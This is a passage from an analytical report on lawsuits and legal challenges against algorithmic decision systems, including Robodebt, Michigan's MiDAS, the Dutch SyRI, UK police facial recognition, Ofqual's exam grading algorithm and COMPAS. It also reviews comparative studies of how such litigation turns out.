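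The state then argued that he was too late. Michigan law gave him six months, and the agency counted from the notices of December 2014. A state appeals court agreed in 2017. Two years later the Michigan Supreme Court counted from the seizure of his tax refund instead, which meant that Bauserman and Broe had met the deadline but a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had not. Under the agency's reading, the time to sue would have run out even for people who had never seen a notice. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2020) noted that Chief Justice Bridget McCormack doubted whether such strict rules should apply to constitutional claims at all.

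The parties next disputed whether anyone could collect damages from the state for violating the state constitution. Governmental immunity, which often protects a state from suits for money, was a weak defense because four justices had agreed in 1987 that it did not cover constitutional violations. The state instead argued that people could already appeal under unemployment law, so the courts had no reason to create another remedy.

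The plaintiffs in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) won by four votes to three in the Michigan Supreme Court. The majority held that people can recover damages for a constitutional violation unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. It found that an appeal over one person's benefits was not an adequate remedy for people challenging how the state had taken their property. Justice David Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature may create a right to damages. Under his view, judges could still have ordered the state to stop, but that would have done little for people whose money it had already taken.

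Almost seven years after Bauserman sued, no court had decided whether the agency had violated his rights. The ruling established only that he had a valid claim if he could prove his facts. The state agreed that October to settle for $20 million, which would be $500 each if divided among 40,000 people.

In a separate federal lawsuit, Patti Jo Cahoo and others sued agency officials and three contractors, including SAS, the company behind Houston's teacher scores. Federal law generally prevents people from suing a state for damages, so plaintiffs sue the officials personally. Those officials have qualified immunity unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ended the claims against two senior officials because of this immunity. The defense favors officials who adopt new technology, because there may be no earlier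 case similar enough to have established the right.

### How Robodebt stayed out of court

Australians could challenge a Robodebt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions but was not a court. Many challenges succeeded. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate. The Canberra Times reported that another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the legal provisions that cast doubt on it.

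The department did not appeal its losses. Each loss cost it only one debt, and it could keep using the same method on everyone else. The people who won had no reason to appeal either, so the legal question did not reach a judge who could settle it for the whole scheme. Officials knew that ignoring the rulings was a problem, and The New Daily (2023) described an email in which one of them worried that leaving a "zero-debt" decision unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box".

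Other people with debts had trouble learning about these victories. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the tribunal's significant first-level welfare decisions and creating a system to alert senior officials to important losses. Both proposals make sense, though neither would force a government to appeal a case it expects to lose.

A court case was harder to ignore. Madeleine Masterton, who had received a Robodebt letter in 2018, sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. In March 2019 the government received legal advice that she had good prospects of winning. It then recalculated her debt, which left her with nothing to sue over. According to Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, a minister told parliament that the government had done this 76 other times. His party had since replaced the government that created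 the scheme, so he had an interest in making it look bad, but the legal advice was an exhibit at the Royal Commission.

Deanna Amato brought the next test case. In September 2019, while her case was pending, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised the government that the scheme was unlawful, according to Royal Commission text reproduced by North Coast Voices. On November 27, 2019, the government agreed to a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid, which avoided a contested hearing about what officials had known.

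Amato's declaration came about 53 months after the scheme began. Counting it as the first binding order is generous, since it covered one person's debt and the government was already abandoning averaging. The agency turned off MiDAS's fraud findings after about 22 months, and Bauserman's case produced no order limiting the system.

Private companies cannot claim governmental or qualified immunity, but they can pay the plaintiff with the strongest case and continue the practice that harmed her. A class action makes this more expensive. Gordon Legal, an Australian law firm, filed one over Robodebt eight days before the Amato declaration.

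### A settlement reached without the key documents

In its first defense to the class action, in February 2020, the government did not dispute that averaging alone gave it no legal basis to claim a debt. But it denied that it had to return the money. It argued that some people really had been overpaid, so it could keep what they owed even though it had calculated their debts unlawfully. It also denied owing anyone a duty of care, which the plaintiffs needed for their negligence claim.

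In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money. The two sides settled that November, on the day the trial was due to start. By then the government had returned $707.9 million. The refunds were a major gain for the plaintiffs, but they left a much smaller claim, mostly for interest. Compared with that claim, the $112 million settlement looked generous. Justice Murphy approved it in June 2021.

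The plaintiffs had also alleged that ministers and officials knew the scheme was unlawful, which, if proved, could have brought them much higher damages. Murphy saw little evidence that they knew, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission, set up in August 2022, found much more. It collected 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Lawyers in the social services department had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By March the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when it had become apparent that it was unfair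 and probably illegal.

Many of the documents had never come out in the class action, despite discovery. Legal privilege, which usually lets a party withhold its lawyers' advice, may be part of the reason. Murphy's judgment was reasonable on the evidence he had. But a judge who approves a settlement depends on the evidence the two sides can present, and the government held the most important evidence.

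In September 2024 two members of the class asked for permission to appeal the settlement, relying on the new documents. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful and would cause harm, or to have been recklessly indifferent to those risks. The government agreed to a new settlement in July 2025. Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved it in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), calling the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

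### What the payments covered

After the plaintiffs' main legal costs, the 2021 settlement came to about $260 for each of the 394,000 people expected to receive a share. It left about 202,000 others with nothing, mostly because the government had calculated their final debts from their own payslips or bank statements.

The second, much larger settlement provides $475 million in compensation, of which $35 million goes to the company that financed the case, and up to $73.5 million more for legal and administrative costs. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, which makes an average of roughly $3,500 each. Claimants can choose a fixed payment, which is $1,750 for most of those who paid an unlawful debt and $1,000 for certain others who can show a loss. They can also ask for an individual assessment, which pays up to $50,000 for a recognized psychiatric illness. Parliament passed a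 law in September 2026 exempting the payments from specified rules, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the aim was to keep the payments from being taxed or counted in income tests for benefits.

Only about a third of eligible people had registered by March 2026. Beach considered this neither impressive nor troubling, and noted that some eligible people probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. That seems right, and it means the people Robodebt hurt most may be among the least likely to collect. One objector to the settlement pointed out that people in severe hardship often could not afford to see a doctor at the time, so they have no medical records to prove their distress.

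Money cannot make up for some of the harm. A refund with interest can roughly repay what people lost, but it does not undo years of being treated as a cheat. Murphy's judgment mentions a mother who said that her son took his own life after the government demanded a debt he did not owe. The new settlement lets people claim for a psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The court expects to finish the individual payments by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

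Robodebt also lost the government money. InQueensland (2023), citing the commission's findings, reported that the scheme was supposed to save $4.7 billion but saved $406 million and cost $971 million. Getting better legal advice at the start, and following it, would have cost the government far less.

### Whether governments behaved differently afterwards

Both governments stopped using their systems years before they paid any damages, so the damages did not end either system. But the prospect of losing in court probably helped end Robodebt, given the timing of the Solicitor-General's opinion and the Amato case.

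*Bauserman* should make Michigan agencies more careful, since they now know that returning the money may not end their liability. The state legislature could limit that risk by creating an adequate remedy. That might also be better for claimants, provided it was quicker than a constitutional lawsuit.

Australian taxpayers, not the people who designed Robodebt, paid for the settlements. A different party was in power by the time of the second one, and when Attorney-General Rowland announced it in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, she blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies" of the previous government. A new government can embarrass its opponents by settling generously, which weakens the deterrent for whoever runs the next program.

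The clearest changes came from the inquiry, which recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a body to audit them, and access to the algorithms for independent experts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now advises all agencies whose decisions a tribunal can review to learn from the results. This is only guidance, but it addresses the failure to learn from tribunal decisions that kept Robodebt going.

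Centrelink has since faced more legal problems. In October 2026 the government invited more than 50,000 people to seek compensation for unlawful payment suspensions, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). The same month it resumed cancelling some people's payments as a penalty, despite welfare groups' warnings of unresolved legal concerns, as The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reported. The largest class action settlement in Australian history did not make the government wait until the legal questions were resolved. The settlements may still have had some effect, since nobody can count the bad programs that officials dropped for fear of another Robodebt.

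## Challenges based on privacy, equality and fair trial, including those that failed

The plaintiffs in Idaho, Michigan and Australia had lost money or care. People who have suffered no such loss can also challenge a system on the ground that it violates a fundamental right such as privacy, equal treatment or a fair trial. European judges have heard such claims from people the system had barely affected, which lets courts intervene earlier. The results have been mixed. Dutch judges struck down a fraud detection law in 2020. British police lost a case over facial recognition the same year but kept using it, and Wisconsin's highest court had already accepted the use of a secret risk score in criminal sentencing.

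### A Dutch fraud law that nobody could check

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system") to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Several public bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, would ask the social affairs minister to combine their records. Software then compared the records with a risk model. As the state explained in The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the model gave points for each warning sign, more for less probable signs, and flagged cases above a cut-off. After a human check for errors, the minister sent the agencies a risk report on each person who seemed worth investigating.

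The SyRI law, in force since 2014, allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that the list left out. The government did not have to tell people that it had processed their records or filed a report on them. A report could stay on the register for two years, and the police could ask to see it. As far as the judges knew, the government had run only five projects under the law. It had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

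A coalition of civil rights groups and two writers sued in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them later. The court dismissed the writers' claims as inadmissible but heard the claims of most of the groups. A US federal court would probably have dismissed the groups' claims too, for lack of standing.

The groups relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which means under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. The interference must also be necessary in a democratic society for an accepted aim, such as the country's economic well-being. To decide whether it is necessary, judges use proportionality review. British courts divide this into four questions:

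1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have worked without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

The Dutch judges agreed with the state that welfare fraud was a serious problem, that a government may use risk profiles to find it, and that nobody had to prove in advance that SyRI would work. But they ruled that the state had not struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, largely because of its secrecy. The state told the court that SyRI compared existing records using a simple decision tree and did not learn by itself. It would not disclose the model or the warning signs it used, because people might then change their behavior to avoid detection.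 The judges said they therefore could not check whether the state's description was correct.

The court accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning (a technique in which software works out its own rules from data), and it did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. But the law did not rule out deep learning, and combining so much data created a risk that the model would treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The state had to show that its safeguards dealt with this risk, which it could not do while keeping the model secret. No independent body reviewed projects in advance, and the committee that advised the minister consisted of agencies with their own interest in catching fraud.

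The state reasonably worried that publishing a list of warning signs would help people who cheat avoid detection. The judges suggested that other legal safeguards could make up for the public's lack of insight into the model. SyRI might have survived the challenge if an independent auditor had been given confidential access to the model.

The court ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for the groups that won and the people they represented. It did not order the state to release the risk models or delete the data, so the groups won without learning how SyRI worked. It also left in place a broader provision that lets the same agencies exchange data, and parliament could still pass a better version of the SyRI rules. The ruling came less than two years after the groups sued but more than four years after the first project under the law.

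### Facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police were much more open about their system. They announced each use of live facial recognition on social media and put up signs near the cameras. The software converted every passing face into a set of measurements, compared these with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people, and calculated a similarity score. If the score passed a threshold, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. The system almost immediately deleted the facial data of people who did not match. The police used it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

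Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that police facial recognition cameras had caught him twice in Cardiff, once on a shopping street and once at a defense exhibition. No officer spoke to him either time. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020 (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*).

The first successful ground was that the police's use of the system was not "in accordance with the law", because their policies left individual officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category covered people "where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. Bridges's second successful ground followed from the first. Data protection law required the police to assess the risks to people's rights, and their assessment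 had wrongly assumed that they were complying with Article 8.

His third win is the most relevant to other AI systems. Under their equality duty, British public bodies must give proper thought to eliminating discrimination. Bridges did not claim that this software was biased, but his expert witness, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said that such systems often are, and that the police could not rule out bias without knowing what data the software was trained on. An executive from the manufacturer's group replied that the data included roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but he would not release the details because they were commercially sensitive.

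The police also offered statistics from one of their officers. The system had produced 290 alerts in about a year, of which 208 were wrong. About 98% of both the correct and the incorrect matches involved white people, so the officer saw no sign of ethnic bias. But he did not know who had walked past without setting off an alert, because the system had deleted those faces. Ethnic minorities accounted for 1.5% of the false matches. A fair system would produce that share if they were also 1.5% of passers-by, but if they were only 0.5%, they would have been about three times as likely as white people to be wrongly matched.

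The judges ruled that the police had breached the equality duty by never finding out, either directly or through independent verification, whether the software was biased. They did not try to settle that question themselves. The manufacturer's secrecy might be understandable, they wrote, but the police could not hand their own duty to a supplier. This is a demanding rule for any public body that buys AI from a company unwilling to reveal its training data. However, a good independent test on faces of known sex and ethnicity could probably satisfy it without the company revealing that data.

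Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges agreed with the High Court that the effect on him had been negligible, and held that the number of other people scanned did not change this because the balance was "not a question of simple multiplication". They treated his complaint as one about two particular occasions, and allowed that the answer might differ in a challenge to a general policy. Even so, the reasoning is unconvincing for a technology that works by scanning everyone to find a few. It would also make proportionality a weak ground for challenging AI systems that do a little harm to each of millions of people. The Dutch judges had been more willing to count the scale of SyRI's data processing against the state.

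His other failed ground concerned a policy document required by a 2018 law. The law took effect after both deployments, and the data protection regulator had not yet issued guidance on the document when the High Court heard the case, so the judges left the police to improve it.

### How the police kept the technology

Bridges received a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. Both sides had agreed that a declaration was enough, and the judges adopted the police's proposed wording. A declaration states what the law is without ordering anyone to do anything, so strictly speaking there was no binding order whose timing could be measured. The police could fix most of the faults by writing more precise policies and checking the software for bias.

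London's Metropolitan Police later had its own detailed policy. The 2024 version led to what *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) calls the second major court challenge to the technology in England and Wales. One claimant, Shaun Thompson, had a much more concrete grievance than Bridges. The system had mistaken him for his brother, who was on a watchlist, and officers had stopped him in central London, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. The other claimant was Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

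Thompson and Carlo lost their challenge to the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy in April 2026, in the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The judges found the policy clear enough, and its safeguards strong enough, to meet the standard of the European Convention on Human Rights, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Thompson and Carlo had not brought a separate claim under the equality duty. The court remarked that the risk of race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. The claimants planned to appeal.

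A man whom the system misidentified therefore lost, while a man it had never matched to anyone had won. The outcomes differed mainly because of the quality of the written rules. Rules about watchlists and locations are useful because they limit what an individual officer can do and give people something to enforce. But *Bridges* only made the use of live facial recognition more orderly, and by 2026 the police had a judgment in their favor. People who want to abolish the technology will probably have to persuade Parliament.

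### Two British algorithms withdrawn in August 2020

In the same month as the *Bridges* ruling, the British government dropped two other algorithms before any judge had ruled on them, including the Home Office's "streaming tool", which rated visa applications red, amber or green according to how much scrutiny they needed. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded but only 48.59% of red ones, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). That gap does not prove that the tool was unfair, since an accurate tool would also rate weaker applications red. The stronger objection was that the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities that automatically received red, and that refused applications counted as "adverse events" that could keep a nationality on the list. Past refusals therefore helped to justify future ones.

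The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the Home Office's visa algorithm with help from Foxglove, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology. The challenge began in October 2019 with months of letters, according to Foxglove's *papers filed for judicial review of the Home Office's visa algorithm*. The claimants filed court papers in June 2020, according to Computer Weekly, and Asian Voice's *JCWI to legally challenge “discriminate” Home Office's digital visa application screening process* (2020) dates the first reports of the claim to June 18. Government lawyers wrote on August 3 that the Home Office would stop using the tool, and it did so on August 7, roughly 300 days after the challenge began.

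The Home Office denied that the tool discriminated. It agreed to ignore nationality while it redesigned the process, and to carry out and disclose equality and data protection assessments for any replacement, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). Those promises gave the claimants some of what a court might have ordered, but no court ruled on whether the secret list was lawful, so other departments had no precedent to follow.

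The other algorithm set school grades in 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, including the A-levels that decide university places in England. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students, and the algorithm, designed by the exams regulator Ofqual, adjusted the results to match the school's past performance. It did not adjust the teachers' grades for groups of five or fewer students, which favored private schools. It lowered the predicted grades of about 40% of students, according to Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm* (2020).

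Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, explained the basic difficulty to the House of Commons Education Committee (*The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). Suppose that 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss it by doing badly on the day. The algorithm in effect had to choose those 200 in advance, from statistics and the teachers' rankings, and each could reasonably feel like an A student who never had a chance to prove it. Taylor said that a better algorithm would not have solved this.

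Foxglove sent its first legal letter on behalf of Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old student, on August 12, the day before the results came out. A formal letter threatening judicial review followed on August 14. On August 17, the government and Ofqual reversed their policy and announced that students would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's.

The legal threat probably mattered much more in the visa case. Press criticism in 2019 had not stopped the tool, and the Home Office agreed to stop using it in a letter answering the claim, shortly before it would have had to defend a secret list of nationalities in court. Publicity may still have helped. The Digital Freedom Fund (2020), which paid for part of the litigation, thought the media campaign had likely influenced the decision. The Home Office's explanation, reported in Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm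 after legal challenge* (2020), was that it had already been reviewing the tool.

In the exam case, public anger would probably have been enough to force the reversal without legal action. Scotland had abandoned a similar system before Foxglove sent its first letter, as the press release in Statewatch's *UK* (2020) mentions. Foxglove says more than 250,000 people signed Parfitt-Ford's petition. Taylor told Parliament that the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept the grades. Further legal claims were on the way, including one from Greater Manchester Combined Authority, but its *GMCA letter to Ofqual, 17 August 2020* (2020) is dated the day of the reversal.

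The law did influence Ofqual, though less visibly. Over the final weekend, the education secretary wanted to let students appeal using their mock exam results. Taylor testified that Ofqual considered this inconsistent with its statutory duty to award valid grades, and by Sunday evening it had decided that using teachers' grades was the only orderly solution. Clear duties in a regulator's founding law can thus affect a decision within hours, much faster than a lawsuit, which usually takes months.

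The exam algorithm was also the easiest to protest against. Students across the country received their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Visa applicants lived all over the world, could not vote in Britain and did not know that the list existed. People in their position depend much more on a lawyer willing to spend a year asking questions.

### A secret risk score at sentencing

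Eric Loomis unsuccessfully challenged the use of a COMPAS score at his sentencing in Wisconsin. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because the company kept its method secret, so he could not dispute the score's scientific validity. He also objected that the program took gender into account.

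In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected Loomis's arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score "if used properly". The sentencing judge had explained that other, independent factors supported the score, so the score had not determined whether Loomis could safely be supervised in the community. According to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the justices acknowledged that studies had raised concerns about race and that Wisconsin had not tested the program on its own population. Their main response was to require every presentence report containing a score to include a written warning listing the program's limitations. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) quotes this requirement.

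Judges have always relied on impressions of a defendant that nobody can inspect, and a statistical score could be more accurate than a hunch. But judges have to give reasons, which a lawyer can dispute on appeal, and a warning about the score is a much weaker safeguard. A judge can learn from it that the score may be unreliable for some groups, but not whether this defendant's score is too high or by how much. The judge can then ignore the score, which makes it useless, or trust it about as much as before.

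The ruling left COMPAS in use. Equivant sells the program, and its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents the ruling as confirmation that Wisconsin could keep using it. The court left room for a later challenge if judges failed to understand the program's limits, but such a challenge would be hard to win. Under an earlier Wisconsin case listed in Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, defendants have to show that the judge relied on an improper factor. Defendants who cannot examine the formula will struggle to prove that the score was wrong, and if the judge lists other reasons for the sentence, they will also find it hard to prove that the score affected it.

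### Who had to explain the system

The missing tests led to a defeat for the police in *Bridges* but only to a required warning in *Loomis*. The outcomes differed mostly because of who had to explain the system. The Dutch state had to justify its interference with private life, and the South Wales force had to investigate possible bias, so gaps in the evidence hurt the government, whereas in Wisconsin they hurt Loomis. A legislature that wants courts to oversee AI could therefore achieve a lot by requiring deployers to show that their systems have been properly tested. Judges could recognize that test results were missing without being experts in machine learning.

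The courts also disagreed about how much of a safeguard human review provides. The Wisconsin justices were reassured because a judge had weighed the score along with other facts. The Dutch and British governments argued unsuccessfully that the analysts and officers who checked each match provided a similar safeguard. The Court of Appeal pointed out that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, and that an officer's check did not show the police whether their software was biased. The Court of Appeal's view is better, since someone who sees only the output of a secret program has little basis for overruling it.

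## Studies that compare many lawsuits

The lawsuits described so far are well known partly because most of the plaintiffs gained something from them. To find out how typical they are, researchers have collected disputes over automated systems and compared the results. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) compares 168 disputes from 19 countries. Of the 120 that had ended, 102 (85%) went in favor of the people challenging the system, but this success rate is much weaker evidence about courts than it seems.

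### Access to evidence

Stewart searched two legal databases for disputes between 2012 and 2025 and read through about 800 results, then added enforcement actions by US agencies and cases that journalists, academics and advocacy groups had found. The study included only cases in which an algorithm played a material role in a decision against identifiable people and someone challenged it through a court, a regulator or a formal administrative process.

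He then coded how much the challengers had learned about the system:

- Full access meant that they had the input data, the outputs, and either the program's logic or enough comparable cases to argue that a different input would have changed the result.
- Partial access meant that they saw outputs or could infer a pattern from overall data, but had no inputs or logic.
- No access meant that the system stayed opaque throughout.

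A settlement of at least $50,000 counted as a success, as did a judgment or injunction against the defendant or a formal finding by a regulator.

Challengers with full access succeeded in 45 of 51 finished cases (88%) and those with partial access in 56 of 58 (97%). Those with no access succeeded in only 1 of 11 (9%), and that challenger won through public and legislative pressure rather than evidence. Explanations from the organization made little difference. Among people with access, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whether they had received a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. Four challengers had a detailed explanation but no access, and all four lost. Four cases are too few to prove much, but the result makes sense because a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 still cannot check whether it is right.

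The data have serious problems. The study's main table contains 28 cases without access, but its appendix lists 38. In the appendix, 94 of the 101 finished cases with access were successes, compared with 1 of the 14 without, so the gap remains. Some entries are wrong. Stewart credits the Dutch plaintiffs with full access to SyRI, although the state refused to disclose the risk model and lost largely for that reason. The study omits the Houston teachers' lawsuit, in which secrecy also helped the plaintiffs. Stewart lists a housing group's suit over a rental chatbot as ongoing, but Barcott (2024), in *AI Lawsuits Worth Watching*, reported that it ended in a consent decree in January 2024. Other entries are not lawsuits, such as Amazon's own decision to abandon a hiring program, which the study counts as a success.

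Stewart coded all the lawsuits alone, but the rule for borderline cases is a bigger concern. In those cases, Stewart coded challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about a system, and as having no access if their claims stayed general. Judges tend to dismiss vague complaints whatever access the challengers had, so the rule itself partly produces the link between access and outcomes.

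Stewart also warns that the link between access and success "almost certainly reflects selection effects". Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. Plaintiffs who obtain the records and find nothing wrong may drop the case before it counts as a loss. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong, and the strength of the claim would then explain both the access and the win. The study therefore cannot show that plaintiffs who now lose would win if they could see the evidence. Stewart argues that it is unfair for a claim to fail because the plaintiff never saw the evidence, rather than because the evidence is against it.

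### Losing before the evidence matters

Stewart records six cases in which plaintiffs had full access to evidence and still lost. All six were suits against online platforms, including *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Force v. Facebook*. He attributes the losses to Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In his account, plaintiffs must first obtain evidence and then show that the law recognizes their claim, and these plaintiffs failed at the second step.

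Judges dismissed all six of these cases at the start, before any discovery, so Stewart's account has the order backwards for them. In one, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court held, without relying on Section 230, that the family of a man killed in a terrorist attack had not alleged enough to make Twitter responsible. The cases show that a legal rule can defeat a claim however bad the algorithm is. They also show that a company with a strong enough legal defense may never have to disclose its internal records, which is worse for plaintiffs than Stewart's account suggests.

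### Letting people test the system

Stewart proposes letting people test a system before they sue. Someone who received an unfavorable decision would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the version that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and see how the score changed, while the company kept its code and training data secret.

In an invented example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to explain why the year matters. Maria could also appeal if a change moved her more than 15 percentile points in the ranking, even if the outcome stayed the same.

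This would have helped people in Idaho, who could not find out why their budgets had fallen. It is a poor fit for fraud detection because cheaters could use the queries to learn what to avoid, so Stewart would have licensed representatives run those tests. A company might also make the test copy behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did with emissions tests, and for this Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators.

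The proposal would add less in a case about a chatbot, since anyone can already send a chatbot altered questions. The most useful part in such a case would be the duty to keep the version that was running when the harm occurred. Fifty queries would also be far too few to find a dangerous behavior that appears once in a million conversations.

### What lawyers said about their victories

Other reviews rely on the judgment of people who litigated the cases. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) reports on a workshop that June where the organizers asked each presenter the same questions, such as how they had learned about the algorithm and whether they got the remedy they wanted. The lawyers described early wins, mostly over a lack of notice and explanation. They also said that the cases took enormous resources and that arguments about notice might get harder as these systems became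 common.

A year later the organizers held a second workshop to examine what had happened after the court victories. *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019) describes the results, which were often discouraging. In Washington, D.C., public defenders had persuaded a judge to reject a violence risk score for a boy awaiting sentence for robbery. They had found only two studies validating the test, one an unpublished master's thesis. But the ruling covered only that boy, and after the judge moved to another court, the judge's successors went back to ordering the test. In Arkansas, the assessment that replaced the unlawful formula found about 30% of people in the program ineligible, although the eligibility criteria had not changed.

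The Oregon case went better. Disability lawyers there discovered that the state had programmed a 30% cut in everyone's care hours into its assessment tool. With the Idaho ruling as a precedent, the state quickly accepted an injunction and restored the hours. Most challenges to test-based teacher scores also succeeded, according to an expert witness who had testified in several of the 15 lawsuits over them. Congress had removed the federal incentives for using the scores, so the lawsuits were not the only cause of their decline. SAS, the vendor in Houston, was by then marketing its system abroad.

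Richardson and colleagues concluded that litigation at best pauses bad ideas, and recommended judging a lawsuit by whether the agency itself changes. This test usefully corrects Stewart's coding, which records Idaho as a success in 2016. But used alone, it would make Idaho look like a failure, even though the plaintiffs have kept their higher budgets for years.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, studied ten years of US benefits cases and interviewed lawyers and plaintiffs. Its report, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020), found "mixed results" and noted that relief "can be temporary and is almost always delayed". Judges also disagreed about how much an agency must explain. Courts in Idaho and West Virginia accepted notices that did not mention the algorithm, while a federal court in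 Arkansas required the notice to refer to it.

These three reviews are not independent confirmations, because the lead lawyers from Idaho and Arkansas took part in all three projects and all three discuss the Houston case. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas examined a broader sample of 71 federal and state court dockets on disability, unemployment and food benefits. The errors came from flawed data, poor design choices and limits inherent in the software, and Gules-Guctas concluded that they were not isolated glitches. This supports the view that Idaho's problems were common, though it does not show how often courts fixed them.

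### Counting new lawsuits

Several databases track AI litigation more generally. *DAIL*, run by George Washington University's Ethical Tech Initiative, includes cases from the filing of the first complaint. Its creator said in GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI* that anyone who waits for published decisions might be a year or two behind.

The number of cases is growing quickly. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026), citing an analysis on JD Supra, gives 7 cases in US federal district courts for 2022, 22 for 2024 and 94 for 2025. OpenAI was a defendant in 71 of the 168 cases in that dataset (Stewart's dataset is the same size by coincidence). The consulting firm J.S. Held counted 42 new suits between April and June 2026, 35% more than in the previous quarter, in *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges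 Emerge* (2026).

These totals depend heavily on what the compilers count as an AI case. *AI on Trial*, a set of 500 hand-coded cases described in the Press Council of South Africa's *Beyond regulation*, includes 92 about the legal profession and only 49 about the use of AI in public administration. The counts are good evidence that more people are suing and that copyright holders are prominent among them. They do not measure whether the lawsuits changed how anyone builds or uses AI.

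### How long federal cases take

U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* gives the median time from filing to the end of a civil case in the federal trial courts. The figures below are in months and cover cases that ended in the year to September 30, 2025. Many of the suits against AI developers are pending in the Northern District of California and the Southern District of New York.

| How far the case got | All districts | Northern California | Southern New York |
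| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ended without court action | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Ended after court action, before the pretrial stage | 18.8 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| Ended during or after the pretrial stage | 15.9 | 15.0 | 14.1 |
| Reached trial | 30.7 | 36.9 | 51.7 |
| All cases | 15.6 | 7.7 | 5.6 |

The national median of 15.6 months is misleading because one district, Northern Florida, accounted for 148,428 of the 355,243 cases. Its median was 47.7 months, and almost all of its cases ended before the pretrial stage. That is why the national median for cases that ended before pretrial is higher than the median for cases that ended at the next stage. The two other districts give a better idea of how long an ordinary case takes.

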